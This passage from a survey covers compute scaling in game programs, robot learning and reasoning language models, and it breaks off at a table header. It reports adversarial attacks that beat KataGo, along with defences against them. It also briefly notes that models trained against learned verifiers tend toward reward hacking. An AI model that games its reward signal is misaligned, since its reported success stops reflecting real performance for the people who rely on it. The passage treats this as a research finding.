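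Whether more training or more search uses less total compute depends on how many moves the program will play. For a 9×9 network that needs 500,000 FLOP per evaluation, raising training compute from 1.6 × 10^15 to 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP adds about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, while cutting the search from 960 positions to 64 saves about 4.5 × 10^8 FLOP per move. The savings exceed the extra training compute after about 32 million moves. Jones had expected that gaining strength would take much less compute at inference than in training, because inference has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position that might occur.

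Strength rose smoothly with compute and board size, with no sudden jump that would suggest a new insight. Jones cautioned that this might be specific to Hex. Silver and colleagues also reported smooth learning in AlphaGo Zero, while Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, describe large gains from small increases in training time, followed by plateaus. The two accounts are compatible if a single run first rises steeply and then levels off, as individual runs did in Hex. Jones's straight line comes from taking the best of many runs. A smooth curve for overall strength also doesn't predict when a program will learn a particular skill. For example, AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early.

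### Where the laws change or break

The slope of 500 points does not carry over to other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They expressed their results as a power law, with a player's expected score against an opponent given by

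E = 1 / (1 + (C₂/C₁)^α)

where C₁ and C₂ are the two players' training compute and each has the best network size for its budget. Both games had α = 0.55, which is equivalent to 220 Elo points for ten times the compute. They calculated that α is about 1.3 for Hex. A player with twice its opponent's compute would therefore score about 59% in Connect Four or Pentago and 71% in Hex. (Jones's own rule of thumb, that doubling the compute wins two-thirds of games, corresponds to α = 1 and so slightly understates his results.)

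Neumann and Gros could not explain why their results differed from those for Hex, but suggested that the cause was either the games themselves or the networks, since Jones varied network depth and they did not. They also found that with ten times the compute, the optimal network is about four times as large. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks far smaller than the optimal size implied by this trend. Either DeepMind could have used its compute better, or a trend from small games doesn't extend to Go and chess.

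*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that the law reversed in two other games, draughts and Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds. In both, strength rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware programs trained with different settings became stronger still, so the programs had not reached perfect play.

The likely cause is that nearly empty positions make up an unusually large share of the common training examples. Players of both games remove pieces until few are left, so many different games finish in the same positions. The largest Oware networks learned these endings better than the smaller ones did, but their estimates of opening positions improved at first and then got worse. The gain is worth less than the loss, because a search can solve the endings anyway, while the opening needs good judgement. The evidence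 for this explanation is clearer in Oware than in draughts, and Neumann and Gros found that leaving late positions out of the training data does not solve the problem.

The chess network without search also solved more puzzles when Ruoss and colleagues sampled training positions evenly than when they sampled them as often as they occur in human games. In Oware, a forecaster with data only from the smaller networks would have extrapolated a straight line upwards and been wrong about the larger ones. Knowing how the game ends would have given the forecaster some reason to doubt that extrapolation.

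### Beating superhuman Go programs

In 2026 a strong Go program no longer requires DeepMind's resources. In *AutoGo*, Jang describes a rebuild in which he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to run the experiments. He reports a 77% win rate over 104 games, with an uncertainty of about 8 percentage points either way, against a recent version of KataGo, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method with far less training compute. A preliminary count puts AutoGo's training at about 3,000 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 464,000 chip-hours for AlphaGo Zero. However, the chips differ greatly, and the count does not list AutoGo among the programs that learned from scratch.

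A 77% win rate would normally mean a lead of about 210 Elo points. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how long each side searched, since search alone added more than 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. Jang also mentions preliminary signs that strength grows predictably with both training and search, as it did in Hex.

Even a reliable win rate against one opponent can be a poor measure of strength. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo itself. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. By the Elo formula, that win rate would put the program about 600 points ahead of KataGo, yet human amateurs easily beat the program.

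The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a large ring, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to prevent the capture. People can also learn the attack. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs that the attacker had not trained against.

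A rating cannot reveal such a weakness, because it averages results over the opponents a program has played. Jones notes that Elo ratings assume that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, so no set of Elo ratings can fit all three results. Self-play can also miss the weakness, because KataGo learned mostly from positions that arise when it plays itself, and these rings are unlikely to form in those games.

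More search reduced the problem, but the attacker still won 72% of its games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. Search helps only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly, and here the network kept misevaluating the ring until its capture was close. KataGo remains stronger than the best humans in ordinary play, though by a limited margin. In 2026 the leading South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap.

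*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. In the second, attacker and defender trained against each other in repeated rounds. The third replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the design that language models use. Some of these programs resisted the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat the three defences in 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring, so training on examples of the attack had not taught the networks to tell in general when a ring of stones is in danger.

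## Robots

A Go program knows the exact rules of its game, sees the whole board and can play millions of practice games without breaking anything, but a robot has none of these advantages. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Russell said chess is easier than the real world because the program knows the rules, nothing on the board is hidden and the game is short. By contrast, a five-year doctorate involves about a trillion muscle movements, which nobody plans in detail. Russell described AI progress as removing simplifying assumptions like these one by one, each time multiplying the range of things AI can do by about a thousand.

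Practice is also slower and riskier for robots than for Go programs. A computer can apply the rules of Go perfectly and very quickly, but a real arm can only practise in real time, and a failed attempt can damage the arm or whatever it is holding. Simulators are faster, but they model friction and contact imperfectly.

Russell's work on self-driving cars in the 1990s shows how much a full view of the surroundings matters. In simulation, with perfect perception, the Berkeley cars could drive safely for a long time. On real roads, the software could not detect and track other vehicles and pedestrians reliably enough, especially at night or in rain and fog. A car changed lanes and overtook by itself on a motorway in 1987, but Waymo did not open a service without safety drivers to the general public until 2020. Russell pointed out that a taxi driver spends about 100 million seconds at the wheel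 in ten years. A program that made a dangerous mistake once in a million seconds would make about 100 such mistakes in that time.

### Planning a short way ahead

Engineers often deal with an imperfect model by planning only a short way ahead and replanning constantly, a method called model-predictive control. At each step, the program observes the situation, predicts the results of many short sequences of commands, and picks the sequence with the best predicted result, such as the one that ends closest to the target. It carries out only the first command or two, then starts again.

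For example, a gripper is 10 cm from a cup, and the program plans two moves of 5 cm. Because of friction, the arm covers only 80% of each commanded distance. If the program followed its original plan, the gripper would stop 2 cm short. With model-predictive control, the program measures the remaining 6 cm after the first move and plans two moves of 3 cm. Each move covers 40% of the remaining distance, so after ten moves the gripper is within a millimetre of the cup, although the program's model of the arm is still wrong.

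A robot's joint can turn by any angle, so a planner can't give every possible command its own branch, as a Go program can with moves. Many planners use the cross-entropy method instead. They draw a few hundred random sequences of commands, keep the best tenth or so, and draw the next batch near those. After several rounds, most samples lie close to a good plan. Like Monte Carlo tree search, the method concentrates computation on promising actions, but the number of rounds is usually fixed.

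### Planning inside learned world models

Model-predictive control needs a fast, accurate model, and nobody can write exact equations for how a crumpled towel moves. A world model is a neural network that learns to predict the effects of actions, as MuZero's does in games. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, released in 2025, learned from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It turns a camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how a command would change the list. The planner then searches for commands that would bring the list close to the one produced from a picture of the goal. Meta reported that arms in two new laboratories picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%, but planning each action took about 16 seconds.

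In *DeepJEPA*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to use computation more selectively in this kind of planning. In most of their simulated tasks, the planner examines 300 sequences of five predicted steps in each of 30 rounds, or 45,000 predictions per plan. Many of these are of an arm moving through empty space, which is easier to predict than contact with an object. The network can therefore use up to four passes for each prediction. After each pass, a small added component estimates whether another would noticeably reduce the error, and if not, the network stops.

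Jin and colleagues present this as an application of Russell and Wefald's value of computation, the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. However, the network learns to estimate how much a prediction will improve, which is only a rough substitute for how much the decision will improve, because a better prediction often leaves the decision unchanged. If the worst sequence the planner keeps has a cost of 4.0 and the best one it drops has a cost of 4.6, then corrections smaller than 0.3 cannot change which sequences it keeps in that round. The researchers prove this in general for corrections smaller than half the gap.

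The extra passes came at plausible moments. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the share of predictions that received more than one pass rose from 1.2% just before contact to 9.0% at contact, although the training data had no contact labels. The effect on success was much less clear.

| Simulated task | Best fixed number of passes | Adaptive passes | Spread of adaptive result between runs | Average passes |
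|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | 84.0% | 85.3% | 4.2 points | 1.03 |
| Moving one cube | 79.3% | 79.3% | 8.1 points | 1.00 |
| Moving two cubes | 72.7% | 74.0% | 3.5 points | 1.26 |
| Moving three cubes | 74.0% | 77.3% | 7.6 points | 1.22 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 10.7% | 11.6% | 2.5 points | 1.02 |

Every gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, and the largest is five more successes in 150 attempts. The researchers also used these same results to choose each task's stopping threshold, which favours the adaptive version. They do not claim a proportional saving in time, because a whole batch of predictions may have to wait for the few that need another pass. The experiment applies metareasoning directly to robot planning, but it is weak evidence that metareasoning helps.

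### Learning to grasp

Google's QT-Opt system does most of its work in training and plans very little. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, trained a value network on real attempts to pick objects out of a bin. Given a camera image and a possible movement, the network estimates the chance that the attempt will eventually succeed. Training moves each estimate towards

target = reward + γ × (value of the best next movement)

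where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later success count for less. The reward is 1 for lifting an object and 0 for failing, with a penalty of 0.05 for each step before the end. With γ = 0.9, a movement that leads to a situation worth 0.8 has a target of −0.05 + 0.72 = 0.67. Repeating this calculation passes the value of a successful grasp back to the movements that prepared for it.

To choose a movement, the program tries 64 at random, keeps the best six and tries 64 more near those. It looks only one movement ahead because the value network accounts for what comes later. The robots still learned to prepare for a grasp, for instance by knocking over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up.

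Seven robot arms made 580,000 attempts over four months, which took about 800 hours of robot time. A simple hand-written program that succeeded 15–30% of the time made the early attempts, and the learned program took over once its success rate reached 50%. The robots checked whether each attempt had succeeded, so they could practise unattended at night and at weekends.

QT-Opt succeeded in 96% of attempts to grasp objects it had not seen in training, compared with 78% for an earlier Google method trained on 900,000 grasps. The final 28,000 training attempts, made by the program itself, added only about 5% to the data but raised its success rate from 87% to 96%, probably because they exposed the mistakes it was still making.

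The task was still narrow. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) notes that the gripper always approached from above. When Kalashnikov and colleagues asked a robot to empty a bin of 28 objects in 30 attempts, it succeeded in only two of five trials, because the last few objects were often small and stuck in corners. The program also did worse with less information. In shorter training runs, it succeeded 53% of the time with the camera image alone and 70% when it also received the gripper's height and whether it was open.

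### Practising in simulation

In 2018 OpenAI trained a program to turn a block to requested positions with a human-like robot hand, using no practice on the real hand. The program practised in simulation for the equivalent of about 100 years, which took thousands of processor cores about two days. To prepare it for errors in the simulator, OpenAI randomly varied the friction, weights, sizes and other properties, a method known as domain randomisation. When a tracking system supplied the block's position, the real hand managed a median of 13 rotations in a row, compared with zero for a program trained without the random variation. But the variation made learning much slower. Without it, about three years of simulated practice was enough to learn the task in simulation.

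A 2019 version learned to manipulate a Rubik's cube from about 13,000 years of simulated practice. It solved the cube in 60% of trials when the solution needed 15 turns and in 20% of the hardest trials, which needed 26. A conventional program computed which turns to make, and sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. OpenAI disbanded its robotics team by 2021, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba cited the shortage of data.

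Simulation has worked better for walking. In 2019 researchers at ETH Zurich measured how the motors of their four-legged robot ANYmal responded, trained a network to imitate them and put that network into the simulator. In 2021 a group there trained ANYmal to walk on rough ground in about 20 minutes on one GPU by simulating thousands of copies at once. In 2022 an ANYmal completed a Swiss mountain hike with 120 metres of climbing without falling. It took 78 minutes, about the time suggested for people. Walking is probably easier to simulate than handling objects because the robot mostly touches the ground with its feet and can correct a slightly misplaced step, while a hand has to control an object that can slip between its fingers.

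### Models that follow instructions

A useful household robot also has to understand requests. A vision-language-action model is a language model that accepts images and has been trained further to output movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) wrote movements as strings of numbers, so it could learn them the same way as text. Google reported that RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had learned only from robot recordings. RT-2 could use what it had learned from the web to follow new instructions, but *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's physical skill was still limited by the robot recordings in its training data.

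Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics (2025) applied the same approach to a stronger language model. After at most 100 demonstrations per task, it reportedly succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of eight new short tasks.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) describes a model with 5 billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. A smaller network inside it starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into the next 50 commands. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, which usually takes half a second or less, and then the model computes new ones. The system keeps revising its movements, as model-predictive control does, but it doesn't compare alternative plans. A separate world model can supply a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which specifies the goal more precisely than words can.

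The model also learned from failed and clumsy attempts. People marked mistakes and rated each attempt from 1 to 5, and in use the prompt always specifies a 5 with no mistakes. Performance was worse without these labels.

The company ran all of these tests itself. Ai and colleagues tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it three to six instructions in a row. It did significantly better than two earlier π models. It also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavier arms that had never been used for laundry in training, about as well as experienced human operators did on their first tries with remote control. However, a person had to coach it through each step before it could put a sweet potato into an air fryer.

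### Success at unfamiliar sites

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test, run in September and October 2026, with 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Evaluators made up tasks using whatever was at hand, then ran two systems on each without knowing which was which. They compared five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). None of the eight received extra training for the tasks.

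No system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any of six categories, which included stacking, opening and closing, and using tools. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated 1–4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. These figures depend on which tasks the evaluators chose, so they do not directly measure how often a robot would succeed at ordinary housework.

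The general-purpose models did surprisingly well against the specialised robot model. In 901 direct comparisons, they got further with the task in 394 and less far in 265. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did better than the specialised model, while Grok 4.7 did worse.

Training on site made a large difference. Nguyen and colleagues trained each robot model on 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded with the same robot in the same place as the test. π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence, then succeeded in 84% of attempts with a single research arm and 93.6% with a pair of arms. The tasks differed from those at unfamiliar sites, so the difference in success rates does not exactly measure the effect of the demonstrations. No model completed any of the five tasks on a walking humanoid robot, even after this training.

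Overall scores also don't show how much results varied by task. With the single arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer every time but never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer and placed the marker in 88% of attempts. The models' ranking without extra training poorly predicted their ranking after it. A forecast about robots therefore needs to specify the machine, the task and the amount of local training.

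### Whether performance follows a scaling law

The most direct recent evidence on scaling comes from the Chinese company Xiaomi. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects with hand-held grippers, which cost less to collect than the same data from robots. To measure the effect of data, Xiaomi trained versions of its model on different shares of 20,000 hours, then gave every version the same further training on robots. It tested them on four household tasks, such as putting away shoes, in places that were not in their training data.

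| Hours of gripper recordings | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

From 2,500 hours upwards, the failure rate fits a power law well, dropping by about 19% each time the data doubles. If this continued, a 95% success rate would take about 200 times as much data as the largest run, or 4 million hours. This extrapolates far beyond three data points, which the developer measured on tasks that were all in the robot training data. Success also rose with model size, from 61% with 2.6 billion parameters to 79% with 10.5 billion. But model size affected the accuracy of movement predictions less than the amount of data did, and Xiaomi concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

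*ScaleVLA* (2026) reports that much larger models, with up to 552 billion parameters, did better on four sets of simulated tasks. In a real-world test, the largest version plugged in a charger more reliably than a version with 2 billion parameters. The benefit was greatest where robot data was scarce, so a larger language model can partly make up for the shortage.

More data does not always help. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) found that simply pooling recordings from different kinds of robots often made performance worse. Precision can also be very expensive. In simulation, Xu and colleagues trained an arm to insert a peg into a hole and found that

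log(failure rate) = a × log(N) + b

where N is the number of demonstrations. With a clearance of 10 mm, a was −0.72, so halving the failure rate took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. With a clearance of 4 mm, a was −0.19, and the same improvement would take about 38 times as many. Their formula for the number of demonstrations needed grows without limit as the clearance approaches 2.35 mm. Below that, more demonstrations alone would not be enough, although better sensors or better demonstrations can lower the limit.

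### How fast robots could improve

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, argued in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and that robots have no comparable source of data. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) likewise calls robot data fundamentally harder to scale than images and text from the web, because someone has to collect it physically. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful sooner, so that they can gather data while they work.

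Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, also expects working robots to supply data, but much sooner. In a 2025 interview, he gave a median estimate of about five years until a robot could run a household largely by itself. He has a commercial interest in this being true, but the Xiaomi results are some evidence that robot models can improve with scale, as language models did.

Xiaomi's 100,000 hours amount to about 11 years of continuous recording, far less than Goldberg's 100,000 years. But robots may not need that much data, since they can start from language models that already contain a great deal of information about objects and instructions. Recording the 4 million hours from the extrapolation above would take 2,000 people about a year of full-time work, which a large company could afford. A data shortage lasting many years is therefore less likely for a limited set of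 household tasks.

Running a whole household is harder, because the robot would have to combine skills in ways nobody demonstrated. In a simulated kitchen test, Xiaomi's model completed 80% of basic tasks it had trained on but only 32% of new multi-step tasks. Even a 95% success rate would be too low for many uses, since a robot that did 20 tasks a day would fail about once daily. Levine's five-year estimate looks optimistic, given that success rates at unfamiliar sites were below a third on even the easier tasks in late 2026.

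## Language models trained to reason

A computer can check the answers to many mathematics and programming problems in a fraction of a second, without the human judgement often needed to tell whether a robot has done its task. Language models can therefore train on these problems millions of times, much as a Go program trains by playing against itself. Developers have trained reasoning models this way since 2024.

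### Training on answers that a computer can check

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its network gives a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in a huge collection of text.

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so it can't do a long calculation before it writes the first digit of an answer. Writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, gives it more passes through the network and a place to keep partial results. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell et al., 2025) gives the example of (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π. The expression simplifies to 1 in easy steps, but GPT-4o and Claude, two leading models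 of 2024, never got it right when they had to answer at once.

Reinforcement learning makes the useful chains more probable. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a method in detail. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and trained a version called R1-Zero by repeating four steps:

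1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with a chain of thought and a final result.
2. A program compares the result with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does keeping to the required format.
3. The program works out how much better each answer did than the others: advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
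4. Gradient descent raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Limits on each update keep the model from changing too much at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 1% chance of being right on each attempt would get all 16 wrong 85% of the time, so the method needs problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

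R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in training, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek gave it no examples of how to reason, but its answers grew longer, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often as it went back over its own steps. Length and accuracy both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in training.

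Results depend heavily on the pretrained model. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which grew repetitive as their answers got longer and did not improve meaningfully on AIME. A different 7-billion-parameter model, specialised in mathematics, did improve, to 22.3%. Small models learned more from imitating a stronger model than from reinforcement learning alone. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% after reinforcement learning, while one of the same size scored 72.6% after training on 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had produced with R1, its finished reasoning model. The chess network that learned from Stockfish's scores had a similar advantage, because another system had already done the compute-intensive exploration.

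### OpenAI's o1 and the models after it

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows that o1's accuracy on AIME rises with the compute spent on reinforcement learning and with the compute spent on answering. In both charts, the points lie close to a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of compute adds about the same number of percentage points. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes. With one attempt per problem, o1 scored 74%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

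Developers have since greatly increased both kinds of compute. OpenAI's next model, o3, used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1, and a chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggests that its Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models' scores on several benchmarks at different levels of token use. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it as a fellow with the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it does not necessarily reflect the institute's views. For models released in each half-year, he averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. Later models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. But scores leveled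 off in every period, and the gain per extra token showed no consistent trend.

Each point on these curves averages a different group of models, so the curves don't show how a single model would do with a larger budget. A drop at the highest token counts could mean that some weaker models write at great length.

### Votes and verifiers

A developer can also use inference compute to generate many separate answers to the same question. The simplest way to choose among them is a vote, in which the program returns the most common result. OpenAI reported that a vote among 64 answers raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%. Choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

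Voting does much less for a model that rarely finds the right answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single long answer. On another set of competition problems, 16 answers from GPT-4o used more tokens than one from R1 but barely improved GPT-4o's result. The two models were trained very differently, so these results don't isolate the effect of giving one long answer instead of many short ones, but they do show that extra tokens help little unless the model has learned to use them.

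Voting also stops improving with more samples because it picks the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to pick it. Stanford course slides (2026) give the example of Minerva, an earlier Google model for mathematics. Voting raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains levelled off before 100 samples.

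A verifier, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests, removes this limit because it needs only one right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one attempt is correct is 47% for 64 independent attempts and more than 99.99% for 1,000. Choosing the most common answer would almost certainly fail on the same problem if one particular wrong answer came up 5% of the time.

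The verifier has to use little compute and be very accurate. If one answer in 1,000 is right, and a verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, only about 9% of the answers it accepts will be right. Sampling more answers doesn't change that percentage. A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, so it remains useful even when only one answer in a million is right.

OpenAI's results in competitive programming show that a model can write winning programs without being able to reliably pick them out within a contest's submission limit. A version of o1 attempted the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where each contestant could submit 50 programs per problem. With that limit, it scored 213 points when it chose its submissions using the public tests, tests it had written itself and a learned scoring function, compared with an average of 156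 when it chose at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection method, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

A model trained by reinforcement learning against a learned verifier also tends to find answers that the verifier scores too highly, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used fixed rules to mark R1-Zero's answers. For R1, it also needed learned scores to judge qualities such as helpfulness, but it used the preference-based scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer risked reward hacking.

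Users wait less when a model samples many answers at once than when it writes a long chain of thought. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that longer reasoning needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy than voting among sampled answers did, but that voting could reach it up to 1.6 times faster. Voting can be faster because a computer can generate many shorter answers in parallel, while the tokens of one long answer have to be generated in sequence.

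### Tree search over text

Searching by sampling complete answers wastes computation. If a solution goes wrong in its second step, the rest of it is useless, and a new attempt may repeat a good first step the program already had. A tree search can drop the bad branch and continue from the good step. In an experiment cited by Xiang and colleagues, tree search was nearly four times as efficient as sampling complete answers on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

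DeepSeek tried to build an AlphaZero-style loop. It prompted its model to divide answers into marked steps and searched for solutions using MCTS guided by a pretrained value network. It then trained the language model and the value network on the results and repeated the process.

The loop did not scale up, for two reasons. First, a Go position offers about 250 moves, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every point and has no fixed list of possible reasoning steps. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations from each point, but then the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. Second, the value network has to estimate whether a partial solution will lead to a right answer, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one accurate enough for the model to keep improving. The company concluded that MCTS can improve answers when a good value network is already available,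 and said that its own failure did not prove the method unworkable.

Roll-outs can replace the value network, but they are expensive. Xiang and colleagues searched for a solution to one mathematics problem that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had solved in 8 of 128 attempts. To evaluate each partial solution, they had the model complete it 128 times and counted how often the answer was right. Building one search tree took up to 20 million tokens and half an hour, and cost about $100. If a completion averages 500 tokens, 20 million tokens are enough to evaluate only about 300 partial solutions, whereas AlphaGo evaluated thousands of positions per second. The search also kept abandoning steps from which every roll-out had reached the right answer, which the researchers attributed to MCTS's bonus for rarely tried moves. The search needed the correct answer to score its roll-outs, so it could produce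 training examples but not solve a new problem.

The loop has worked on a smaller scale. Xiang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.4% on school mathematics problems by itself and 51.9% with MCTS. After one round of training on the results, it scored 47.9% by itself and 56.5% with MCTS. One round is little evidence of whether the gains would continue, and DeepSeek's difficulty was in repeating the process.

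*DeepSearch* (2025) moves tree search into reinforcement learning, where it helps find right answers that ordinary sampling misses. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, a record for its size at the time, using 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours. Explicit tree search is thus still useful in research in 2026, though DeepSeek's published recipe for reasoning models does not use it.

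### AlphaProof

Formal mathematics suits tree search much better than ordinary text does. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a statement and its proof are both code, and the computer checks every step. The list of goals left to prove is like a position in a game, and a move is a command, called a tactic, that simplifies a goal or splits it into parts. For example, induction replaces one goal with two, one for the starting case and one for the step from each number to the next. The proof is finished when no goals remain, so Lean can check the result automatically, just as a program can use the rules of Go to determine who won.

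*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's method to this game. Its network suggests tactics and estimates how hard the remaining goals are, and it learns from the proofs the tree search finds.

Unlike a Go program, which can create new practice positions by playing, a theorem prover needs a supply of statements to prove. Google DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. Even a faulty translation can be useful practice, because it is usually still a definite statement that the program can try to prove or disprove. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general ones, and trains on those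 before returning to the original. Training then becomes part of inference, since the program adjusts its weights to answer one question.

Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring at the level of a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and the program took up to three days on some of them, while the contestants had nine hours for all six. According to a Nature Asia press release, the researchers noted limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

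The result showed that AlphaZero's method can work outside games when a reliable verifier exists, but not that olympiad problems require tree search. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-medal scores with reasoning models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Lean's remaining advantage is certainty, because it can confirm that a proof is correct without anyone having to read it.

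### Whether long reasoning is learned search

According to *o1 a technical primer*, o1 uses no explicit search algorithm, but reinforcement learning has trained it to search implicitly in its chain of thought. On this view, the network performs the functions of all of AlphaGo's parts. It generates the next step, evaluates the solution so far and determines when to backtrack, and the text it has written records the search.

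Xiang and colleagues found some support for this in published examples of o1's reasoning. The text often returned to an earlier point, repeated steps and changed direction abruptly, as did their own records of MCTS searches written out in order. They suspect that OpenAI included records of searches in o1's training data, but do not claim that o1 runs a tree search when it answers. R1-Zero weakens that suspicion, since it began to reconsider its steps without being trained on any such records.

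Controlled experiments give better evidence that a network can learn to search. Xiang and colleagues describe one in which some networks learned only the correct paths through mazes, while others also learned the full record of a standard search algorithm finding those paths. The networks that learned the search record did better, and their lead grew with the size of the maze. In another experiment, researchers trained networks on worked solutions with wrong steps inserted, each followed by a marker and the correct step. Accuracy on hard problems rose from 78% to 94%. But these networks were tiny by current standards. When Xiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to revise its own solutions, accuracy improved by only 2%.

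In a chain of thought, a model can use the details of a failed attempt, for instance to rule out the same trick in another branch, whereas MCTS passes only a number back up the tree. But a chain of thought keeps no count of what has been tried, and nothing ensures that the model returns to a neglected alternative. DeepSeek reports that R1 sometimes gets stuck in a wrong line of reasoning. At least one of R1's 64 separate attempts was right on 90.0% of AIME problems, ten percentage points above its average for a single attempt, so it often missed solutions it was able to find.

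"Search" therefore fairly describes what these models do, if it means trying possibilities, judging them and going back. The evidence does not establish the stronger claim that the network has learned something like a tree search algorithm, because most of it is text the models write, which may not match the computation inside the network.

### Exchange rates between training and inference

If inference compute can make up for less training, a forecast based on training compute alone will underestimate what a model can do. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates how far training compute and inference compute can replace each other at equal performance.

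| Setting | Less training compute | More inference compute |
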